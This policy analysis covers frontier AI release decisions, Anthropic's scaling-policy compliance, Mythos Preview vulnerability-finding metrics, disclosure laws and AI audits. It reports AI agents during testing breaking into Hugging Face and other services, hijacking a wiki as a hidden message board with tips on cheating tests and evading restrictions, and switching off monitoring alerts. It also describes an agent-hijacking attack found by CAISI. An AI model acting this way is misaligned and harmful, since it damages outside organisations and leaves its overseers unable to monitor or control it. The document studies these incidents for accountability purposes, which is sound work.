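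In September OpenAI shelved the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. That is better evidence of restraint than the August pause, which followed an attack that the victim had already made public. But customers don't want a model that does things they haven't authorised, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is a harder test of restraint, because organisations were lobbying the company for access.

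### Rules the companies wrote for themselves

In the February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The remaining commitment therefore applies mainly when Anthropic is well ahead and a pause would harm it least.

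Anthropic's worry about less careful rivals is reasonable, and so is GovAI's view that the company should be honest rather than make promises it would not keep. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy what Anthropic would do with a dangerous model if a rival were close behind.

The new version took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, so the looser rules covered the company's most capable model from the first day of internal use. The dates alone don't show that Anthropic loosened its rules because of the model.

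Anthropic may also have broken one of the new rules within weeks. Under section 3.1 of the policy, when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the report's analysis. It published this discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing, but said that day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that giving the model to those partners was a public deployment, so the discussion came late.

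The policy doesn't define a public deployment, so Anthropic could reply that the deployment became public only when it extended access to more than 40 further organisations. The blogger considers that distinction unprincipled, since neither the launch partners nor the later organisations are the general public, and the launch partners run a large part of the internet. The blogger concludes that Anthropic probably broke the rule.

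Under a second rule, Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", which leaves open whether the extra risk was significant. The policy also sets no deadline for making that determination, so the 30 days might never begin. The blogger thinks it is unclear whether Anthropic broke this rule.

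The blogger admits that the dispute is partly over details, and a delay of a few weeks probably harmed nobody. The dispute matters mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The problem with both rules is that Anthropic wrote their vague terms and also decides what they mean. No outsider had the authority to settle the question before the model went to partners.

### Break-ins during testing

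During the year, models being tested at several companies got into other organisations' systems. In some cases the company was not the first to tell the public.

| Developer | Consequence | When it happened | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models entered the systems of three organisations | From April | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| OpenAI | Agents took over a German wiki as a message board | From May | Reuters reported it on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day |
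| OpenAI | Agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites | June | OpenAI acknowledged it after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face and four other services | July | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| OpenAI | Agents intruded into RubyGems, a store of software packages | By mid-September | Third parties reported it before OpenAI acknowledged it |

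According to its technical report, OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier, which shows a gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name the other four services.

The wiki incident raises more doubt about OpenAI's candour. The company's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language reference for programmers that anyone can edit. Many of the edits were tips for cheating on tests and getting round the company's restrictions. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and other researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI officials had already known about them for weeks, according to Reuters' *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist,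 Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That is partly fair, since the wiki was largely dormant and anyone could edit it, but its owners hadn't agreed to host OpenAI's agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, adds that agents had used another message board in a similar way before they attacked Hugging Face. That history should have made the wiki seem much more important by August.

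Four people told Reuters that people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the company's internal records. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, but the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company.

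Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions itself, which counts in its favour. Anadolu Agency reported that they happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so some may have gone undisclosed for about three months. Meta has also said it found its AI systems breaking into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot also disclosed such incidents months afterwards.

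According to a headline on the site that carries ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the testing company Irregular was the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. So a developer that hires outside experts to test its models can still lose control of them. The incidents may also have had one cause, which would make them weaker evidence of bad judgement at each company than they first appear.

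### A promise to disclose more

The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI said its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", as quoted in LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. Misalignment is the industry's word for a model doing things its developers or users did not intend. On 16 September the company published a voluntary procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of such behaviour.

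OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could put several cases in one report or add them to the documentation of a new model. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that any employee can now request an investigation and publication, but the company's technical staff decide whether to publish.

OpenAI aims to publish simple cases of unexpected model behaviour within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those that may require telling someone outside the company, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The most serious incidents are likely to be complex and to affect outsiders, so the people who most need a warning may well wait longest for it.

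A disclosure policy is also of little use for incidents that a company doesn't notice. OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes that finding and a later study in which OpenAI concluded that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The best argument for company judgement is that a developer knows its own models better than anyone else. If OpenAI's findings are right, that advantage may shrink as models improve.

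### California's suit against OpenAI

The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena around the end of the month. He accepted that frontier models can be legitimate tools for cyber defence, but said developers must make sure the models don't carry out attacks during testing (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

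On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled the public about how safely it tested its models, that its conduct was a public nuisance, and that it broke state unfair competition law. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He blames a culture that values growth and rapid development above safety. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot".

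Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that the figure is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were losses of control counted by OpenAI itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from a file uploaded to the wrong place to the attack on Hugging Face.

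OpenAI answered that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had obstructed the investigation. He said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Bonta's lawyers cite the Australian intrusion in reply. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, they describe OpenAI's response to the subpoena as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

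OpenAI's answer is partly persuasive, since Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins too. But several companies can make the same mistake, so the other break-ins don't show whether OpenAI took reasonable care. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, each of the two OpenAI defendants would owe $200,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. An order to change how the company tests models would probably matter more than the penalties.

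### How much release controls would have prevented

Most of the harms in the table arose in testing or internal use. A regulator with the power to block every public launch would not have prevented those harms, because the companies had not offered the agents to customers as a new product. Some officials have blurred the distinction between testing and release. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a statement from the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, describes the July incident as the result of OpenAI having "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI was testing its models in an environment it meant to keep isolated.

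Strict control over release could make break-ins during testing more likely, because a company that has to wait for permission may spend longer running a powerful model internally, where staff give it tools and access that customers might not get. Protecting against these break-ins requires a secure test environment, monitoring that the agents can't switch off, and a duty to warn victims quickly. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of this in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers safeguards at every stage of training.

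The incidents are therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos Preview, or OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are some evidence about other release decisions. OpenAI decided to release GPT-6 Astra partly because it could monitor accounts for misuse, and in July it had failed for more than a week to notice that its own agents were attacking another company. Monitoring customers is a different task from monitoring experiments, and OpenAI strengthened its systems after the July failure and before the release. Even so, the failure is a good reason for someone else to check its monitoring.

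### A fair test of company judgement

The public sees an uneven sample of developers' decisions. Companies announce their pauses, and journalists or victims often expose the break-ins. But if managers overrule safety staff who object to a launch and nothing goes wrong, the public may not learn of the disagreement.

Suppose a company's safety staff ask it to delay ten launches in a year. Managers agree three times and announce each delay. An outsider who sees only the announcements would think the company listens to its safety staff, although it overruled them seven times. The staff might have been wrong in some of those seven cases, but nobody could judge that without knowing about them. A fair test would therefore need a list of every serious request for delay, with what the company knew at the time and what it did.

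Results alone are a poor guide to whether a company judged a release well. A reckless release can turn out harmless if no skilled attacker uses the model that month, and a careful one can still lead to a break-in. A reviewer would have to judge each decision on the evidence available when it was made, and would need records from that time, because people who know how things turned out tend to remember having expected it.

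Comparing companies is harder still. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 could mean that it controls its agents worse than its rivals do, or that it runs more tests or searched its records more thoroughly. OpenAI cautioned that its six published reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. If critics counted admissions, the company that looked hardest for problems would appear the worst, and other companies would learn to look less. To compare companies fairly, a reviewer would have to search each company's records in the same way and divide the incidents by the number of test runs. Staff would also need to be able to speak to the reviewer safely, especially since California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns.

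Company judgement also has to be compared with that of officials and auditors, because a developer that makes many bad decisions could still do better than they would have. In June, the US government cut off Fable 5's users over a problem that, by Anthropic's account, existed in less capable models too. The comparison is difficult because the US framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't see the government's reasons either.

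The California suit may open some of OpenAI's records. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

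## What the public would need to be told

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of Anthropic's first progress report on Glasswing. The company claimed that a great many vulnerabilities had been found, but software makers had patched almost none of them, and it would not release the details that might have explained why. Anthropic had said in the report that fully describing its partners' findings would endanger people who had not yet installed patches, so it gave some examples and totals instead.

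These positions conflict less than they seem to. Publishing a working exploit for an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but publishing the number of reports that turned out to be wrong does not. Lie and Schneier's call for aggregate metrics depends on separating these two kinds of information, which is usually possible but is hardest when a category contains few flaws. If a company announced three unpatched critical flaws in one manufacturer's infusion pumps, attackers would know where to look. The company could instead include those flaws in a total for medical devices, or wait until they are patched before giving a number.

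A harmless figure can still mislead, and the best-known figure about Mythos Preview did.

### Severity ratings on 198 reports

In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports by hand. The contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical.

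The sample is large enough for this purpose. The standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 198), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about twice that. If Anthropic had drawn the 198 reports at random from everything the model produced, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 85% and 93%.

But the contractors probably did not see a random sample. When one copy of Mythos Preview reported a flaw, Anthropic asked another copy whether the report was real and interesting, and used the answer to filter out trivial ones. Staff then sorted the remaining reports and sent the most severe to the contractors. The 89% therefore applies to reports that had already passed some or all of these steps, and does not measure how often the model was wrong before filtering.

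A larger sample gave a worse result. By 22 May, six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and at least high in severity, so they downgraded nearly a third of the real ones to medium or low. The model did worse even though this test was easier than exact agreement, since a flaw downgraded from critical to high still counted as a success. The difference between the samples is too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the first 198 flaws were easier to rate, or the later reviewers were stricter.

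Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the numbers that show the difference. It had also said in April that its forecast of over a thousand additional critical flaws depended on the early results holding up.

### A hypothetical scan of 100,000 pieces of code

Most code has no serious flaw, so even if a model is rarely wrong about any one piece, most of its alarms can still be false. Suppose a model scans 100,000 pieces of code, of which 100 are flawed, and detects 95% of the flaws. These numbers are invented, and only the false-alarm rate changes between the rows.

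| False alarms on sound code | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95 | 1,998 | About 1 in 22 |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 100 | About half |

If two models each find 95 of 100 real flaws, a company could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate for either one. But someone would have to read nearly 2,100 reports from the first model to find those 95 flaws, compared with about 195 from the second.

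The rate in the first column is the share of sound code that the model wrongly reports. Anthropic instead publishes the share of reviewed reports that turn out to be real, which it calls the true positive rate. Statisticians normally use that term for the share of real flaws that a test detects. Nobody can calculate that share for real software, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws.

A tester can estimate a model's detection rate and false-alarm rate by running it on code with a known flaw and on the same code after the repair. Fort ran this kind of test on a repaired FreeBSD function, but one function is far too small a sample to estimate a rate, and the test did not include Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic's May report nor its online dashboard of running totals includes a false-alarm rate on repaired code.

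The rate also depends on the kind of flaw. Many of Anthropic's early findings were memory errors, where a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. A standard tool can confirm these automatically by watching the program run. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 such bugs they sent to Mozilla, found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, were real. No comparable tool exists for a flaw in the logic of a login page, so a record on memory errors doesn't establish the rate for other kinds of flaws.

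### What the recipients found

Many of the people best placed to judge Mythos Preview could not speak freely until Anthropic loosened Glasswing's confidentiality terms in May. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that partners may now share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. In a letter, US congressman Josh Gottheimer had objected to contracts that stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

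The new terms allow partners to publish but don't require them to. A partner may well announce the flaws it fixed without disclosing how many hours it spent on false alarms.

Anthropic's May report includes two of the strongest endorsements. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla's figure is more convincing because developers rarely fix flaws that aren't real. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of the model's reports either company rejected.

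Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collects similar statements from other partners. Palo Alto Networks claimed that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into systems) in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions that such statements don't necessarily show a big jump in the ability to find flaws, because earlier models might have found the same ones.

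The most detailed public account comes from curl, the data-transfer tool. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, waited for weeks, and was then offered a scan by someone who already had access. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes the scan's results, which arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team confirmed one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug.

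The same scan listed about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg still concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found more or harder problems than other AI tools. Those tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. He said they had also found the easy bugs first, and curl is unusually well checked, so his results may not indicate much about how the model would perform on a neglected program.

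In the autumn curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their request. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs at all.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

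Depending on the definition, the scanner was right about 41 of the 45 reports (91%) or 5 of them (11%). The 11% figure is somewhat lower because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Anthropic doesn't seem to say which model the service uses, so the results can't be counted for or against Mythos Preview.

Wrong or trivial reports take time from the people who write patches. In May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day from all sources, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg was spending most of his working days on them. Several maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow down.

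### Seven figures worth publishing

A company could publish each item below without describing any unpatched flaw. The last column covers Anthropic's May report and its dashboard of 2 November.

| Figure and definition | What readers would learn | How a company could flatter it | Published for Glasswing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False-alarm rate:** share of sound code reported as flawed, before and after filtering | How much checking the model's output needs | Test on easy code, or give only the filtered rate | No |
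| **Share confirmed:** share of reports that outsiders judge to be vulnerabilities, with bugs and duplicates counted separately | How far to trust a report | Count bugs and duplicates as successes | Partly |
| **Severity:** ratings by the model, an outside reviewer and the maintainer | How dangerous the findings are | Publish only the model's ratings | Mostly |
| **Patching:** share of reported flaws patched after 30, 90 and 180 days | Whether the search has made users safer | Average only the flaws already patched | Partly |
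| **Cost:** all computing and review costs, divided by confirmed flaws | How cheaply others could do the same | Quote the cost of the successful run | Examples only |
| **Type of software:** the figures above for browsers, medical devices and so on | Who is being protected | Choose very broad categories | No |
| **Misuse:** serious attempts detected and accounts closed, with the number of accounts monitored | Whether the safeguards work | Monitor less and so detect less | No |

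The confirmed share of findings depends heavily on how it is defined. On 2 November Anthropic put it at 94.2%, because outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed. Those were about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates its models had produced, and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious. The 94.2% also excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic had sent to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. These made up well over half of all the findings it had reported.

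Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that the confirmed share includes duplicates and findings that the maintainer won't fix. In November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings were duplicates. VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger and finds it odd that the confirmed share rose in the meantime. Anthropic's definition explains at least part of the rise, since a second report of a real flaw still counts as real.

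Anthropic itself says the number of patches is a more reliable guide than the confirmed share. Between May and November, the share of its reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to about 12%. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, compared them with all 37,966 candidates, and called the result a staggering failure. The comparison is unfair because a maintainer can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. The ledger also omits most details until a finding's disclosure deadline has passed, which may explain some of the difference between 217 and the dashboard's 629.

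Anthropic's own denominator also omits flaws that haven't been reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws that it and its contractors don't yet have the capacity to report. People who run the affected software have a strong interest in knowing how many flaws are waiting to be reported, and publishing that number would tell attackers very little.

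In May the company also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it omits the slow cases. A better method is to track every flaw reported in a given month and publish the share patched after fixed periods. Thirty days would be a natural first period, because Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure deadline for high and critical flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

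The largest totals are the hardest to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says 33 were surveyed. About 200 organisations had access by June, so the estimate assumes that the others did nearly as well as those that answered. They may not have, if the organisations that found the most were also the most likely to reply. Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 patches, or about 7 for every 100 vulnerabilities, though one patch can fix several.

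Cost is easy to present selectively. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but the whole search cost up to $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight. A fair figure would include the failed runs and the reviewers' wages.

Publishing results by type of software would let the public test Lie and Schneier's claim that models do worst on medical devices and industrial controls. The dashboard covers only open-source projects, so a hospital can't learn from it whether anyone has tried the model on infusion pumps.

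Misuse is the most delicate of the seven. A detection rate for each method of attack would show criminals which method to choose, but an overall rate would not. Anthropic has released similar overall figures for tests, though not for real customers. It gave Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking challenges, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that under ordinary access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the access given to verified defenders, the safeguards interrupted 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. With the access given to professional attack testers, the safeguards stopped none and the model completed 34.

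A count of real misuse would need to come with a check on how well the company's monitoring works. The number of detected attempts could fall because criminals gave up or because the monitoring got worse, and an outsider couldn't tell which. If independent testers made some attempts of their own, the company could publish how many of those it caught.

### Proof without details

Anthropic also commits itself to claims that it can't yet explain, by publishing a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Any change to the document changes the code, and it isn't practical to recover the text from the code. Anthropic releases the document once the disclosure deadline has passed, and anyone can then recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one. By November the ledger of hashes had 7,349 entries.

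Once a hash is public, the company can't quietly raise a severity rating or replace a weak finding with a better one. But a hash does not show that the flaw is real, or that the company listed its failures along with its successes. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was published. An outsider would need the complete list of candidates to know whether the published ones were typical.

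### What disclosure laws require

Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require frontier developers to disclose some information about their models. The EU's code of practice also calls for disclosure, but signing it is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
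|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| **For the public** | The developer's safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
| **For officials** | Incident reports and summaries of the risk from internal use | Incident reports, among other filings | The full framework and model report |
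| **Time to report a serious incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A developer could comply with all three and publish none of the seven figures. The rules mainly cover how a company assesses extreme risks, and they let it choose most of the measurements. They don't require the company to show whether a restricted release helped the people it was meant to help.

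California's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow on cyberattacks. It covers an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would seem to exclude an attack on a hospital if a criminal directed the model through each step. The EU code is better suited to such cases, because it requires developers to assess the risk of cyberattacks regardless of who directs them. But the detailed results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

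SB 53 lets a developer redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets and security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. This approach would also be sensible for aggregate metrics, since a company could withhold one dangerous number and still publish the rest.

If legislators require such figures, they will have to define them. A law that required only the share of correct reports would have allowed an answer of either 91% or 11% for the same 45 reports to curl.

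### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Summary figures are useful when there are many findings to count, but much less so when a single discovery might be important by itself. This can happen in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to those systems. The agencies also wrote that the models' abilities had "real implications" for the systems that secure communications. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the agencies did not say which cryptographic systems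 were affected.

Both descriptions could be true. An attack might need a computer that nobody has built yet, or it might work today against a system that few people use. A bank should respond differently in each case, but it could not tell from the statement which one applied to it.

The NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption that a future quantum computer could not break. It told them to remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. It did not claim that anyone had broken these methods, none of which had been approved for such networks. As a stopgap, it accepted larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. On 3 December eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the move in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back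 Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), but they also did not describe the discoveries.

Anthropic had just published four theoretical papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. They concern lattice problems, the mathematical problems behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. One paper gives a method that would let a quantum computer solve some of these problems faster than existing methods, but only with keys far larger than anyone uses. With keys of the size in use, it is much slower. Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical attack and could not. The company now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use, and more in unstructured ones. Before publishing, it showed drafts to outside cryptographers and to the government.

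Matishak and Martin write that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers. The NSA spoke of several companies and left its advice on the lattice standards unchanged, so there may well be other discoveries. Anthropic's papers show that a company can explain a result in detail when it has no practical use to an attacker, but not that it would be safe to explain a result that attackers could use.

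Even then, the agencies could probably have published a good deal without describing an attack:

- how many discoveries there were, and how many companies made them
- whether any attack works against keys of the size in use today
- whether it needs a quantum computer
- whether cryptographers outside the companies and the government have checked it
- when the details will come out, with a hash of each discovery in the meantime

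Whether to name the affected system is a harder choice. Attackers who know which system has a weakness can concentrate their search there, perhaps with similar models. But operators can't replace a system unless they know which one is affected, and widely used cryptography has too many operators to warn in private. The case for naming the system is strong if a safe replacement is ready, because operators can switch to it at once, but without a replacement, the name would mostly help attackers.

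Silence also does harm, because people will compare the methods that the NSA wants removed with those it accepts, and some will conclude that AI has broken encryption that still works. As of 3 December, the agencies had not said which systems were affected or when they would say so. They had judged the threat together with the companies that made the discoveries, and the public could not check their judgement.

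## What an independent audit can check

An auditor bound by confidentiality could have read the details behind the cryptography warning and told the public whether the agencies had judged the threat sensibly. Critics of audits doubt that outsiders can know enough about frontier models, get enough access to them, or stay independent of the companies that build them. Meeting all three conditions at once is hard because outsiders usually get access to a model only on terms its developer accepts.

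People use the word "audit" for different jobs. An auditor can test what a model is able to do, for example by telling it to break into a simulated network. An auditor can also check whether the company followed its own rules, such as finishing its tests before a launch. A third job is to judge whether those rules are good enough, which requires evidence and a view on how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI could follow its framework exactly and still release a model too early if the framework's requirements for safeguards are too weak.

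### From scope to public report

The auditor and the developer first agree on which versions of the model, which claims and what period the audit will cover. A developer may plan to release a cyber-capable model in a filtered public version and a less restricted one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the product it examined but wrong about the company, because a developer runs many versions at once. A favorable report on the public version would not apply to the less restricted one, or to an internal version that can reach the company's own systems.

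How much an auditor can check depends on its access to the model and the company's records. With black-box access, the auditor sends requests and reads the answers as a customer would, but can usually switch the filters off. This can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but can't rule it out, because a better prompt might have succeeded. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings and samples of its training and testing records, so the auditor can look for signs that the model is performing below its ability. White-box access covers the whole model and how the company trained it. With full records of the company's computing power as well, an auditor could notice a large undisclosed training run.

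The auditor then measures what the model can do with its safeguards off or reduced. This testing has risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries in cyber tests at two outside partners.

With the safeguards back on, the auditor tries to get forbidden help from the model. The settings have to match those that customers will get, since a new tool or a looser filter can make the result invalid. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an example of how much patience this work takes. In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Its team found two vulnerabilities but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. After more work, the team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The combined attack succeeded about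 half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer that the agent was using.

CAISI's staff were clearly expert enough, since they found something OpenAI had missed. But if they had stopped at their first assessment, they would have reported that the vulnerabilities were harmless.

A thief who copied the model's files could run it without any filters, so the auditor also examines who can access those files and how the company would detect a theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

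To review the release decision, the auditor reads the checklists, test results and records of objections, and interviews staff. This review could produce a list of overruled requests for delay, which the public never sees. The board gets the full report and the public gets a summary. The developer may correct errors of fact and ask the auditor to remove secrets, but the summary should explain what the auditor could not examine.

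### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a scheme that sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much a reader can rely on the result. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: limited** | Weeks to a few months, black-box | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
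| **2: moderate** | Months, grey-box, with decision records and interviews | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| **3: high** | Several years, white-box, with the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
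| **4: very high** | Continuous, with several separate teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At level 1 the auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of how it made a release decision, while at level 2 the auditor can reproduce some of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its own procedure.

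Level 2 would cost about a hundredth of the usage credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing participants, so money is not the main obstacle for a large developer. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now assess OpenAI. These organisations stand to gain work from audits, though their staff may be right about what audits can achieve.

### Government tests of Mythos Preview

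The UK's AISI has published the most useful outside measurements of a cyber-capable model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April, Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

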